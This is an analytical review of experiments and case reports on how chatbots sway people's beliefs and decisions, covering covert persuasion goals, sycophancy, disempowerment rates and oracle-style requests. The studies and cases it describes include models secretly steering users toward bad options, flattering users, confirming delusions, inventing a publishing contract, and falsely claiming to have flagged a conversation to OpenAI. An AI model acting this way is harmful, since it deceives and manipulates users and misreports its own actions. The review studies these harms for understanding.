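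Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. In the table, "changed sides" is the share of people who crossed the midpoint, among those who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. "Grew firmer" is the share who moved at least halfway to the extreme, among those who began neutral or on the same side. "Committed money" means donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, investing a small extra bonus, or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

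| Subject | Outcome | Gemini told to use cues | Gemini with hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy | Grew firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy | Committed money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Grew firmer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Committed money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
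| Health | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Grew firmer | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Committed money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini influenced people most on investments, less on policy and least on health. On health, the version with only a hidden goal was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants found the chatbot repetitive and poorly informed about supplements, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made it duller. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

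Talking to Gemini changed people's beliefs more than their willingness to commit money. It significantly increased the share of people who committed money only in finance, by 8 to 10 percentage points. People there were investing in whatever mix of funds they had just chosen, so the increase shows that they were more willing to back their own choice, whichever way the model had pushed them. In the US and UK versions, they could lose at most 50 cents or 50 pence.

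These results measure influence, and it is harder to say how much of it was harmful, because putting more money in a risky fund is a mistake for some people and sensible for others. The comparison with cards also combines two differences, since Gemini had a covert goal and could hold a conversation, while the cards had one-sided arguments and could not reply. A group that talked to a version of Gemini with no covert goal would have shown how much of the effect came from conversation alone.

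On every subject, the three countries differed in how often people committed money. Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to commit money on public policy and health, although fewer of them grew firmer in their views. On public policy, Americans grew firmer in their views and donated more often than the British. These rates combine all three experimental groups, including people who saw only cards, so they do not show that Gemini had more influence in one country than another. The policies, funds and sums also varied between countries. For example, Indian participants might be considering farm subsidies while British ones considered taxes on private schools.

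### More manipulative cues, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues also had another language model check every Gemini reply in the public policy studies for manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet people in the two groups changed sides, strengthened their existing views and donated at almost the same rates.

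One explanation is that some cues backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. If the two kinds roughly cancel out, adding more of both will change little. But these are only correlations, and a model may well appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

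Both versions argued one side of the case fluently for at least five exchanges, and this may have mattered more than the cues. Errors in the count could also have hidden a real relationship, since the checking model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult.

The pattern didn't hold in finance or health. In finance, people more often became firmer in their beliefs when researchers had asked the model for manipulative cues, and in health the same instruction raised both measures of belief. Nobody counted the cues in those studies, so it is unclear whether they were responsible. Still, the public policy result shows that counting manipulative remarks is not a substitute for measuring influence. A model trained to stop making people feel guilty could still influence them just as much.

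### Choices with a worse option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided one of these difficulties by including options meant to be clearly bad. Their 233 participants each considered three situations, either purchases or emotional problems. Someone choosing a fitness tracker, for instance, saw one product that met the stated needs and budget and three bad options: a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and one with a low price but a subscription that would eventually push the total over budget. For emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend, the good option was to deal with the problem constructively, and the bad ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

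Participants rated the options before and after exchanging at least ten rounds of messages with one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. The first was instructed to serve the user's interests. The second secretly promoted one of the bad options, and it scored 100 points if the user ended up with that option, 50 for a different bad option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same goal and scoring, plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

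With the neutral assistant, people shifted to a harmful purchase in 28.3% of cases. The figure was 61.4% with the secretly biased assistant and 59.6% with the one that had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for purchases with the neutral and biased assistants, but the lower figures fit the published effect sizes.)

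So the tactics added almost nothing here either. A company could build such an assistant without expertise in psychology, by adding a line to its instructions about which product to sell. Most users would probably not complain. About 87% of the people who discussed purchases with the biased assistant considered it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers had not asked about one directly.

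The choices were hypothetical, however. Participants chose for an imaginary person whose needs and budget the researchers had written, and nobody bought anything. People spending their own money might do better because they look up the seller or ask a friend, or worse because they are tired and in a hurry. The products also had no brand names, which shoppers often rely on. For good ethical reasons, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom may be easier to manipulate.

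For the emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, Sabour and colleagues used research on coping to decide in advance which response was best. This is reasonable when the friend is imaginary and there is nothing else to know about them, but someone with a real friend might have good reason to leave the matter alone for a week. The more a decision depends on facts about the person's own life, the harder it is for an experimenter to say that an assistant led them to a worse choice.

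### Flattery in personal disputes

Sycophantic chatbots flatter users without having a product to sell. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots do this and how it affects people. The study appeared in *Science* six months before the paper on oracle use, which Myra Cheng also led.

The researchers first gave 11 leading models three sets of messages. The first set was general requests for advice. Humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in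 51% of them. The third set described harmful acts, including forging a signature, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm people 49% more often than humans do, seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the first two sets.

The models rarely told people outright that they were right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and suggested that the person had wanted to understand the relationship beyond money.

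Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had talked to the approving chatbot felt about one point (25%) more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

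People liked the approving version better, trusted it more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. They also judged the two versions equally objective, according to Stanford University. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. In their paper on oracle use, Cheng and colleagues report that people who talked to sycophantic or biased models later used chatbots more as oracles.

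The researchers compared approving replies with disapproving ones, without a neutral chatbot, because they found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the third experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants were presumably in the right, and for them an apology might have been a mistake. The experiment shows that a chatbot's attitude affects how certain people are about their own lives, but it shows less about whether it makes their judgments less accurate.

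One possible reason for the effect is that the approving replies were less likely to discuss the other person's point of view. Such a reply may contain no false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy this way, as a bias in which facts people see, and tests it with number sequences. Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "even numbers", when any rising sequence will do. Seeing 8, 10, 12, which fits the real rule, will make them more confident in their guess. Seeing 3, 7, 8, which also fits, would have shown them their mistake.

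In that experiment, people using an ordinary GPT chatbot discovered the rule no more often than people whose chatbot was instructed to give confirming examples. Both groups did worse than people who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, and the ordinary chatbot's users grew more confident over three rounds. This is some of the best support for Ji's claim that accurate information can mislead people. A student who leans towards law, for example, could be misled even if everything they hear about law is true.

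### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Most of these experiments measure influence by how far people's answers move, or by how far they differ from a comparison group's. Neither measure can show whether the influence was manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence that relies on open aims, relevant facts and sound reasons, and that lets people examine the case and reject it. Manipulation bypasses that examination. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes both kinds of influence.

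Suppose a student rates their leaning towards law at 40 out of 100, talks to a chatbot, and then rates it at 75. The chatbot could have produced this 35-point rise by telling them, with a link, that the art school had cut its bursary, or by telling them that their parents would never forgive them for choosing art. The student can check the claim about the bursary, and can change their mind back if the school restores it. The remark about their parents gives them nothing to check and works by making them feel guilty.

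Advice can be manipulative even if it doesn't sway anyone. If the student shrugs off the remark about their parents, somebody still tried to manipulate them. On the definition above, the attempt is wrong even though it failed, because whoever made the remark treated the student's judgement as something to get past.

Knowing that the adviser had a hidden goal is also not enough to establish whether its advice was manipulative. A law school could pay a company to have its chatbot recommend the school, and the chatbot might then list five true advantages but leave out the high drop-out rate. The student can check each advantage but not the reason for the omission. Susser would probably count this omission as manipulation, but it would be very hard to detect from the conversation alone.

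Reading the transcripts for guilt trips and threats can catch cruder cases, but people disagree about what counts as either. When experts labelled a small number of difficult replies from the DeepMind work, their agreement was 0.15 with the checking model and about 0 with ordinary people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A more promising test is whether an adviser is more persuasive when it is right. Good reasons should be easier to find for a true conclusion than for a false one, so influence that works through reasons should favour the truth. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. The rates for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In their first experiment, where people had been unsure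 of their answers, GPT-4.5 persuaded them at least as often when arguing for wrong answers (82%) as for correct ones (76%).

This suggests that being able to inspect an argument gives little protection to someone who can't check it, and few eighteen-year-olds can check a claim about the market for solicitors in ten years. It does not prove that the models were manipulating anyone, since a participant could follow an argument about physics line by line, weigh it honestly and still miss the error.

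Researchers could also reveal the hidden goal after the conversation, confirm which of the stated facts were accurate, and ask for a new rating. People persuaded by facts that were later confirmed would have less reason to return to their original rating than people who had given in to pressure. The test would be imperfect, because participants might reasonably still wonder what the adviser had left out. But researchers would learn more from it about how the influence worked than from the first change of mind.

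### From five minutes to five years

All of this evidence comes from short conversations about matters that are small, imaginary or, in the case of the recalled conflicts, already under way. No participant made a decision as consequential as whether to emigrate. The closest was whether to apologise to someone, which can change a life but which most people can postpone.

It is unclear how long the effects last. A student who feels certain about law at the end of a conversation may feel less certain after a night's sleep. The UK advice trial followed up with participants after two or three weeks, but its chatbot was not designed to mislead them. A single session also cannot show whether the effect of a small push builds up over months, as it did in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation.

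The experiments also cut participants off from other help. Jones and colleagues told them not to consult outside sources, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped them from leaving the browser window in their policy studies, so that nobody would discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. These precautions were necessary, but they prevented participants from getting a second opinion from, say, a relative or a careers office. The results may therefore describe isolated people much better than well-connected ones. That would fit Ji's suspicion that people with few advisers are most at risk, although none of these experiments compared the two groups.

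Researchers can test whether an adviser favours the truth only when the question has a correct answer, and the choice between law and art doesn't have one. They can find out that a chatbot made a student more confident about choosing law, but would struggle to show that the student had become too confident.

Certainty may still be worth measuring for its own sake, since Ullmann-Margalit's converts feel sure there is only one way to go. A one-point rise in how strongly people feel they were right in a quarrel is much smaller than conversion. But none of these experiments measured whether people still took the rejected option seriously, and researchers could easily add a question about that to any of them.

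Ethics committees would rightly refuse to approve a study that randomly assigned students to a chatbot designed to give them false career advice. Researchers could vary milder features of the advice over a longer period, such as whether a chatbot mentions the case against a plan, and record whom people consult and what they decide.

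## Observation of how people hand decisions to chatbots

In experiments, researchers choose the chatbot, usually the time limit and often the problem. To learn what people ask chatbots when nobody has set them a task, researchers need ordinary conversations, which are private and mostly held by the companies that run the chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might be distorting what people believed, valued or did. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had academic posts.

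### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Anthropic illustrates this with someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might give them a wrong idea of how well they would suit other jobs. It might lead them to prioritize pay and titles even though they care more about creative work. Or it might write a cover letter that leaves out their real reasons for applying, and they then send it unchanged.

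A conversation rarely reveals a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this to the potential every doctor has to disempower patients, since doctors control access to drugs and shape how patients understand their illness. Whether a doctor actually disempowers a patient depends on how the doctor behaves. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user who regretted sending a message or described acting on a false belief.

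### Ratings without human readers

To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the 1.5 million conversations. A small language model first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three measures. Software then grouped similar conversations, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

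The researchers compared the model's ratings with a person's ratings of 50 conversations that users had shared as feedback. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses on the four-level scale would be within one level about 62% of the time if all the levels were equally common.

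A sample of 50 is also too small to show how often the model rates a harmless conversation as severe, which matters when severe cases are rare. One such mistake in every 2,000 harmless conversations would produce about 500 false cases per million. The first screening step may prevent many of these errors, but the researchers did not test this, and the step wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Some errors were easy to spot, as when a search for users who treated Claude as their master also found users who had told Claude to call them master.

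### How often it happens

The table gives approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column shows the severe rates as cases per million conversations.

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
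| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 170 |

Distorted actions are the rarest problem at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, probably because of how the levels are defined. A single conversation in which Claude confirms a delusion can count as severe distortion of beliefs, whereas distortion of actions is severe only when the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. A student who let Claude choose between law and art, but otherwise ran their own life, would probably count as moderate at most. The moderate rate may therefore be more relevant to consequential decisions.

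About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one measure, the highest rate of any topic. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development.

The rate for education and career was also below 1%, but this is less reassuring for the student than it seems. The category made up more than a third of all conversations and presumably included a lot of homework. Under the rating instructions, bad advice on subjective matters, including career choices, also did not count as distorting beliefs, so the first measure might well have missed it if Claude had wrongly told the student that law was the better choice for them.

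### From conversations to people

The 770 severe cases per million are conversations, not people who came to harm. Someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them may return to the chatbot every evening and account for 30 of the 770. Someone else may have one alarming conversation, talk to their sister about it the next day and drop the idea.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, so more than a third of the sample was additional conversations from repeat users.

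The share of people affected could also be higher than the rate per conversation suggests. Suppose someone has 500 conversations a year, and each has an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of being severe. Their chance of at least one severe conversation that year is 1 − (1,299/1,300)^500, or about 32%. But severe cases surely cluster among certain people, so most people's risk is much lower than this and a few people's is much higher. The published rates do not show how strongly the cases cluster.

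All three kinds of distortion were more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, though most of the remaining users had at least some human support.

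This is relevant to Ji's suspicion that people with few advisers are most at risk. But isolated people may simply use chatbots more. Some users also told Claude they had come to it because they could not find or afford a professional, so without a chatbot they may have had no advice at all.

### Messages that people regretted

In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, they found signs of actions that did not fit the user's values. They found no actual cases involving value judgements.

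In most of the cases involving actions, a user asked Claude what to say to a partner, an ex or a relative, sent the message Claude had written or coached, and came back upset. The summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of these users had been blocked or rejected, or had made a quarrel worse.

These people pressed "send" themselves and only later felt that the words were not theirs. They are among the closest real examples of what Ji describes. But regret is an unreliable sign of a lost choice. A person whose message is badly received is much more likely to complain about it than one whose message leads to a reconciliation, even if neither message sounded like them. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and researchers would need to know how often that happens to show that Claude's authorship was the problem.

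Counting regrets can also miss cases, because many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, although some had ended relationships or moved home because of those beliefs.

Few of these conversations involved a chatbot pushing a reluctant person. Users typically asked for a verdict or a script, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom objected to what they got. On questions of belief, Claude more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought than invented something false, and the problem usually got worse as the conversation went on. With value judgements and actions, users more often kept returning for the next verdict or message. Relationships were the most common subject of the scripts and decisions, followed by careers.

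### Approval of disempowering conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares its text with Anthropic. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so more generous ratings for some subjects, such as relationships, than for others, such as coding, don't fully explain it.

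Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values. This drop is less informative than it seems, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Approval also fell in cases of actual distorted value judgements, but while developing their method for detecting these, the researchers found no real examples to check it against. Approval stayed above average when users had actually adopted a false belief.

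These ratings matter because developers often train models on people's approval. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which estimate how much people would like an answer, favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. Training with that model would therefore probably leave the rate of disempowering answers to these artificial prompts about the same.

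### A rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so the researchers also used them to look for changes over time. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before that, but the rise took several months, and a new model would presumably have had most of its effect at once.

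The mix of people who give ratings may have changed instead. Suppose 1,000 people each rate one conversation in a month. Of those conversations, 300 are rated to complain about simple mistakes, and 50, or 5%, have disempowerment potential. If a better model later prevents 200 of the complaints, the same 50 conversations make up 6.25% of the remaining 800. The share has risen by a quarter even though the number of conversations with disempowerment potential hasn't changed.

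People also talked more about relationships and other high-risk subjects over the year, but this cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects as well. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. The researchers could not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Eight ways to ask

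Sharma and colleagues judged whole conversations, while Cheng and colleagues, in their study of oracle use, examined how people phrase single requests. The Cheng paper appeared in September 2026, and a December revision makes narrower claims. Cheng and colleagues distinguish four tasks people might bring to a chatbot. For each, a person can ask the chatbot to supply the answer, which they call an oracle role, or ask for help in reaching one. Here is how the student with two offers might phrase each kind of request.

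| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or other people | Interpreter: "Why do I keep putting off my portfolio?" | Contextualizer: "What are some common reasons for putting off a portfolio?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Was Dad unfair to call art a hobby?" | Deliberator: "How might Dad and I each see that remark?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I accept the law offer?" | Strategist: "How could I go about comparing the two offers?" |
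| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write an email turning down the art school." | Editor: "Make my email to the art school more polite." |

The categories don't separate high-stakes requests from low-stakes ones. Cheng and colleagues' examples of oracle use include asking for a plan for the evening and for a text message saying that one can't make it. A high rate of oracle use therefore doesn't mean that people are handing over important decisions.

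The researchers used a language model to sort more than 68,000 prompts from two public collections. About 60,000 came from WildChat, which covers 2023 and early 2024, after a filter removed clearly impersonal prompts. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. The eight roles covered 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts.

More than 90% of people's requests were for an answer when they wanted to understand or judge something, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do. The first figure may have more to do with how people talk than with chatbots. Someone worried about a friend's text will naturally ask "does she sound upset?", and hardly anyone would ask even a close friend for a list of possible interpretations.

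### What 52 people had been asking

Public collections may not represent private use, so Cheng and colleagues also asked people to donate their complete ChatGPT or Claude histories. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Those 52 contributed about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. People willing to donate their histories are probably heavier users than most and more relaxed about privacy.

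Oracle requests made up a growing share of these people's personal questions. But the earliest three months of data contain 82 messages from three people, and the latest three contain 23,714 from all 52, so part of the trend could reflect a change in who was using chatbots. As a share of all messages, oracle requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, which could be chance, and the researchers found no clear increase when they followed the same individuals over time. They did find an increase when they left out requests for writing and editing.

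Within individuals, the clearest change over the last two years of data was in requests for judgement, such as asking whether someone had behaved unfairly. The odds that a message made such a request rose by about 80% a year for work and learning, and doubled each year for relationships. Requests for a decision, such as asking what to do, showed no clear change in either area.

The finding about judgements is also one of the better supported, because the model labelled requests for judgement more reliably than some other kinds. Two people checked 30 prompts with that label, and each agreed with 27 of the labels. When they checked 30 prompts labelled as requests for an interpretation, one agreed with 9 labels and the other with 14. Cheng and colleagues also report a steep rise in requests for interpretation, but that finding deserves less confidence.

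Before seeing the results, the participants described how they thought they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision fourth, but it came first. They ranked asking for considerations on both sides second, but it came second to last.

Some of this mismatch may arise because the model can classify only what people type, which may differ from what they want. A student who writes "should I accept the law offer?" may be hoping for a discussion, and would then reasonably report using the chatbot to think things through. Still, after seeing the analysis with examples from their own messages, 51 of the 52 accepted it as accurate, and about two thirds expressed surprise.

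When asked about their use of AI in general, 23 of them said they used it more than they would like, 25 said their use was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. When describing one change they would make, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI for answers of this kind. Nobody has followed up to see whether they did.

### Strangers and flatterers

To test whether people ask chatbots for verdicts more often than they ask other people, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were facing, such as whether to take a job offer or apologise to someone. About half knew they were talking to an AI model. The others thought they were talking to another participant, but were also talking to a model. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages from people who knew they were talking to an AI and 11.1% of messages from the others.

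People treated the AI more like an oracle, but 51% of the group who believed they were talking to a stranger also asked for a verdict at least once. The models may have replied differently when playing a human, which could account for some of the gap. After the conversation, the two groups had shifted their views on the decision by about the same amount. However, people who made at least one oracle request shifted about 30% further on average than those who made none. Asking for a verdict may have made them easier to sway, or people who were less sure to begin with may have been more likely to ask for one.

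The chatbot's manner may matter too. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a model that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering model, 5.5% to the challenging model and 4.4% to the balanced model. The flattering and challenging models had similar effects, possibly because both took sides.

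Over the three weeks, the increase in oracle requests was statistically significant for the flattering model but could have been due to chance for the balanced model. This is weak evidence that the trends differed, since one trend can be significant and another not even when the two are nearly the same.

### Do people simply like to defer?

Anthropic describes the users in the Claude study as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and Claude as going along with it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high approval ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as disempowering in itself. Children defer to parents, and patients to doctors. Delegating a decision can also be a reasonable way to exercise one's freedom, as Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argued.

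This reading explains a good deal. Nobody tricked these users into asking, they liked the answers, and many people will also ask a stranger for a verdict. Of the 52 people who donated their histories, 81% said they used AI for personal questions because it was there when they needed it, and 65% because it was quicker or easier than asking a person. Some of what looks like a wish to defer may just be a preference for convenience.

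It explains what people say on reflection less well. Of the 52 people, only 6 leaned towards wanting an AI system to tell them what to do, while 22 leaned towards wanting help to reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. However, they answered just after seeing their own messages sorted into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second label sounds much more respectable.

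One participant said they hand decisions to AI "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life" and otherwise prefer to work things out alone. This fits Ullmann-Margalit's guess that people find opting hard to face, though it is one person's account. If this pattern is common, people defer to AI most on the decisions they would most want to be their own.

Approval ratings can't settle whether handing decisions to chatbots harms users. If a thumbs down counts as evidence of harm and a thumbs up counts as evidence that the user hasn't noticed the harm, no rating could count against the worry. The most plausible interpretation is that many people want a verdict when they ask for one, and some of them later wish they had wanted it less, though it isn't obvious which preference reflects what they really want.

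### What a transcript leaves out

Both research teams acknowledge that they could not see most of what happened outside the chat. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not connect a conversation to one the next day in which the same user reported a bad outcome. Cheng and colleagues could follow the 52 people over time, but they measured only what people asked, not what they did with the answers.

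Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Anthropic says its study of personal guidance cannot measure whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. About 22% of the people who sought guidance mentioned having also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The true share is probably higher, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot whom else they have asked.

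The transcripts also don't show the users' values, which two of the Claude study's three measures depend on. Suppose a student asks Claude to write an email turning down the art school, and sends it unchanged. The transcript could be identical whether the student had always wanted to be a lawyer or wanted to be an artist and was afraid to tell their parents. In the first case Claude saved them ten minutes, but in the second the email may have ended something they cared about.

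Even complete information about these outcomes would not test Ji's central claim, which is about meta-capacity, the ability to form and revise one's aims. Sharma and colleagues state that their definition covers outcomes, not capacities. For example, a person can send one message that misrepresents them and still be perfectly able to write the next one well. Someone else could gradually lose the habit of questioning their aims even though all their beliefs are true and all their messages are sincere.

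The student who drifted into law with the help of accurate, clearly labelled salary rankings is a case of this second kind. Claude would have told the student nothing false, made no moral judgements for them and made no decisions at their request. Those conversations would probably rate as none or mild on all three of the study's measures. The study therefore provides little evidence either way about the harm that Ji considers distinct from the familiar ones.

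Dependence is a closer measure of people's capacity to decide for themselves. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, including some in which users asked whether to shower or eat first. But depression or exhaustion can also make such choices difficult, and a single conversation isn't enough to tell whether the person could have made them alone a year earlier.

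## Case reports of people led towards a false or changing future

Chat transcripts rarely show what a user did afterwards. Journalists can keep following a person after the chat and find out how the advice harmed them, though they usually choose people with unusual stories.

A case report can show that a sequence of events is possible and how each step led to the next, but not how common it is. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users. If it led one in a million of them into a serious mistake, 500 people would be affected. If it led one in 10,000, the number would be 50,000. Newspapers might print the same few dozen stories in either case.

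### The security guard's poems

Ji opens with a case from a 2025 article by Gao in the magazine *Phoenix Weekly*. A man who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard in Guangdong, in southern China, spent his spare time reading and writing poems. A chatbot answered him at length and praised his work. Ji calls the chatbot a "rare interlocutor", so the man probably had few other readers. At this stage the praise was flattering but not clearly false, since the poems may have been good. He could easily have tested it by sending a poem to a magazine.

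Over several months, the chatbot went from praising the guard's poems to making promises about them. It described them as worthy of public inscription and proposed that he authorise the use of his copyright. It then claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% share of royalties, but no negotiation was taking place. The earlier flattery probably made the claim easier to believe, since a large advance seems less odd to someone who has been told for months that his poems are exceptional. Publishers commonly pay authors about a tenth of the price of a printed book, so a friend who had published one might have found the 30% suspicious. The guard could also still have asked for the publisher's name and telephoned.

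Next, the chatbot gave him a real meeting place in his town and told him to look there for an agent with the contract. The real address made the story more convincing, but also gave him something he could check in person. He prepared carefully for the appointment, but the meeting never happened. Eventually he realised that the chatbot had invented the agent and the contract.

The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou, in another province, to ask for an explanation. The lack of redress is most obvious here, but it probably mattered earlier too. Someone who doubts a human agent can call the agent's firm, but the guard could only ask the chatbot, which was the source of the story.

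The case shows that flattery and false content can together keep someone believing in an imaginary future for months. It is weaker evidence for the illusion of opting. Ji doesn't mention the guard resigning or turning down another offer, so the guard may not have given up any alternative. He also wasn't choosing between two futures, because he believed somebody had offered him one. False content, flattery and the lack of redress seem to explain most of what went wrong.

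He also seems to have remained able to question the promise. He worked out that the contract was false, kept the evidence and went to demand an answer. We would learn more from knowing whether he still writes and whether he now shows his poems to anyone.

The case also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. He might have found a poetry group, paid a dishonest publisher to print his book, or kept writing with no readers.

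### Another promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court has since considered a much smaller dispute with some of the same features. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, writes that a user asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025 and received the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the company that developed and operated the chatbot.

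The court dismissed the claims in January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. According to Liang, Chinese courts now decide such cases on whether the company was at fault. A user therefore needs more than a wrong answer to win, and this case suggests that a chatbot's promise of money is not enough either.

The guard might have had a stronger claim, since he was told an elaborate false story over several months, while the other user got one wrong address. He would still have had to show what the company should have done differently. A fault rule is defensible because no developer can prevent every false statement, but it leaves people who believe in an invented future to bear much of the resulting harm.

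### Three weeks of false discovery

The best-documented case of a long conversation going wrong is probably that of Allan Brooks, who ran a small business in Canada. *“AI Delusion” Is Spreading, and Chatbots Are Starting to Fool Users* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula with unlimited potential. He also came to believe that the technology the world runs on was in imminent danger, and that the world's fate depended on what he did next.

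The conversation ran to about a million words over 300 hours. Nolan, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a paranoid state. If all 300 hours fell within those weeks, he talked to ChatGPT for about 14 hours a day, which would have left him little time to talk to anyone who might have disagreed.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, later studied the full transcript. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A person who believes ChatGPT has warned the company has less reason to contact it to seek redress, and may take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

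Brooks escaped the delusion with the help of Google's chatbot, Gemini, which had no part in the earlier conversation and gave him a useful second opinion. This suggests that chatbots don't only narrow what people can question. Afterwards he feared that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, and he felt that the technology had betrayed him.

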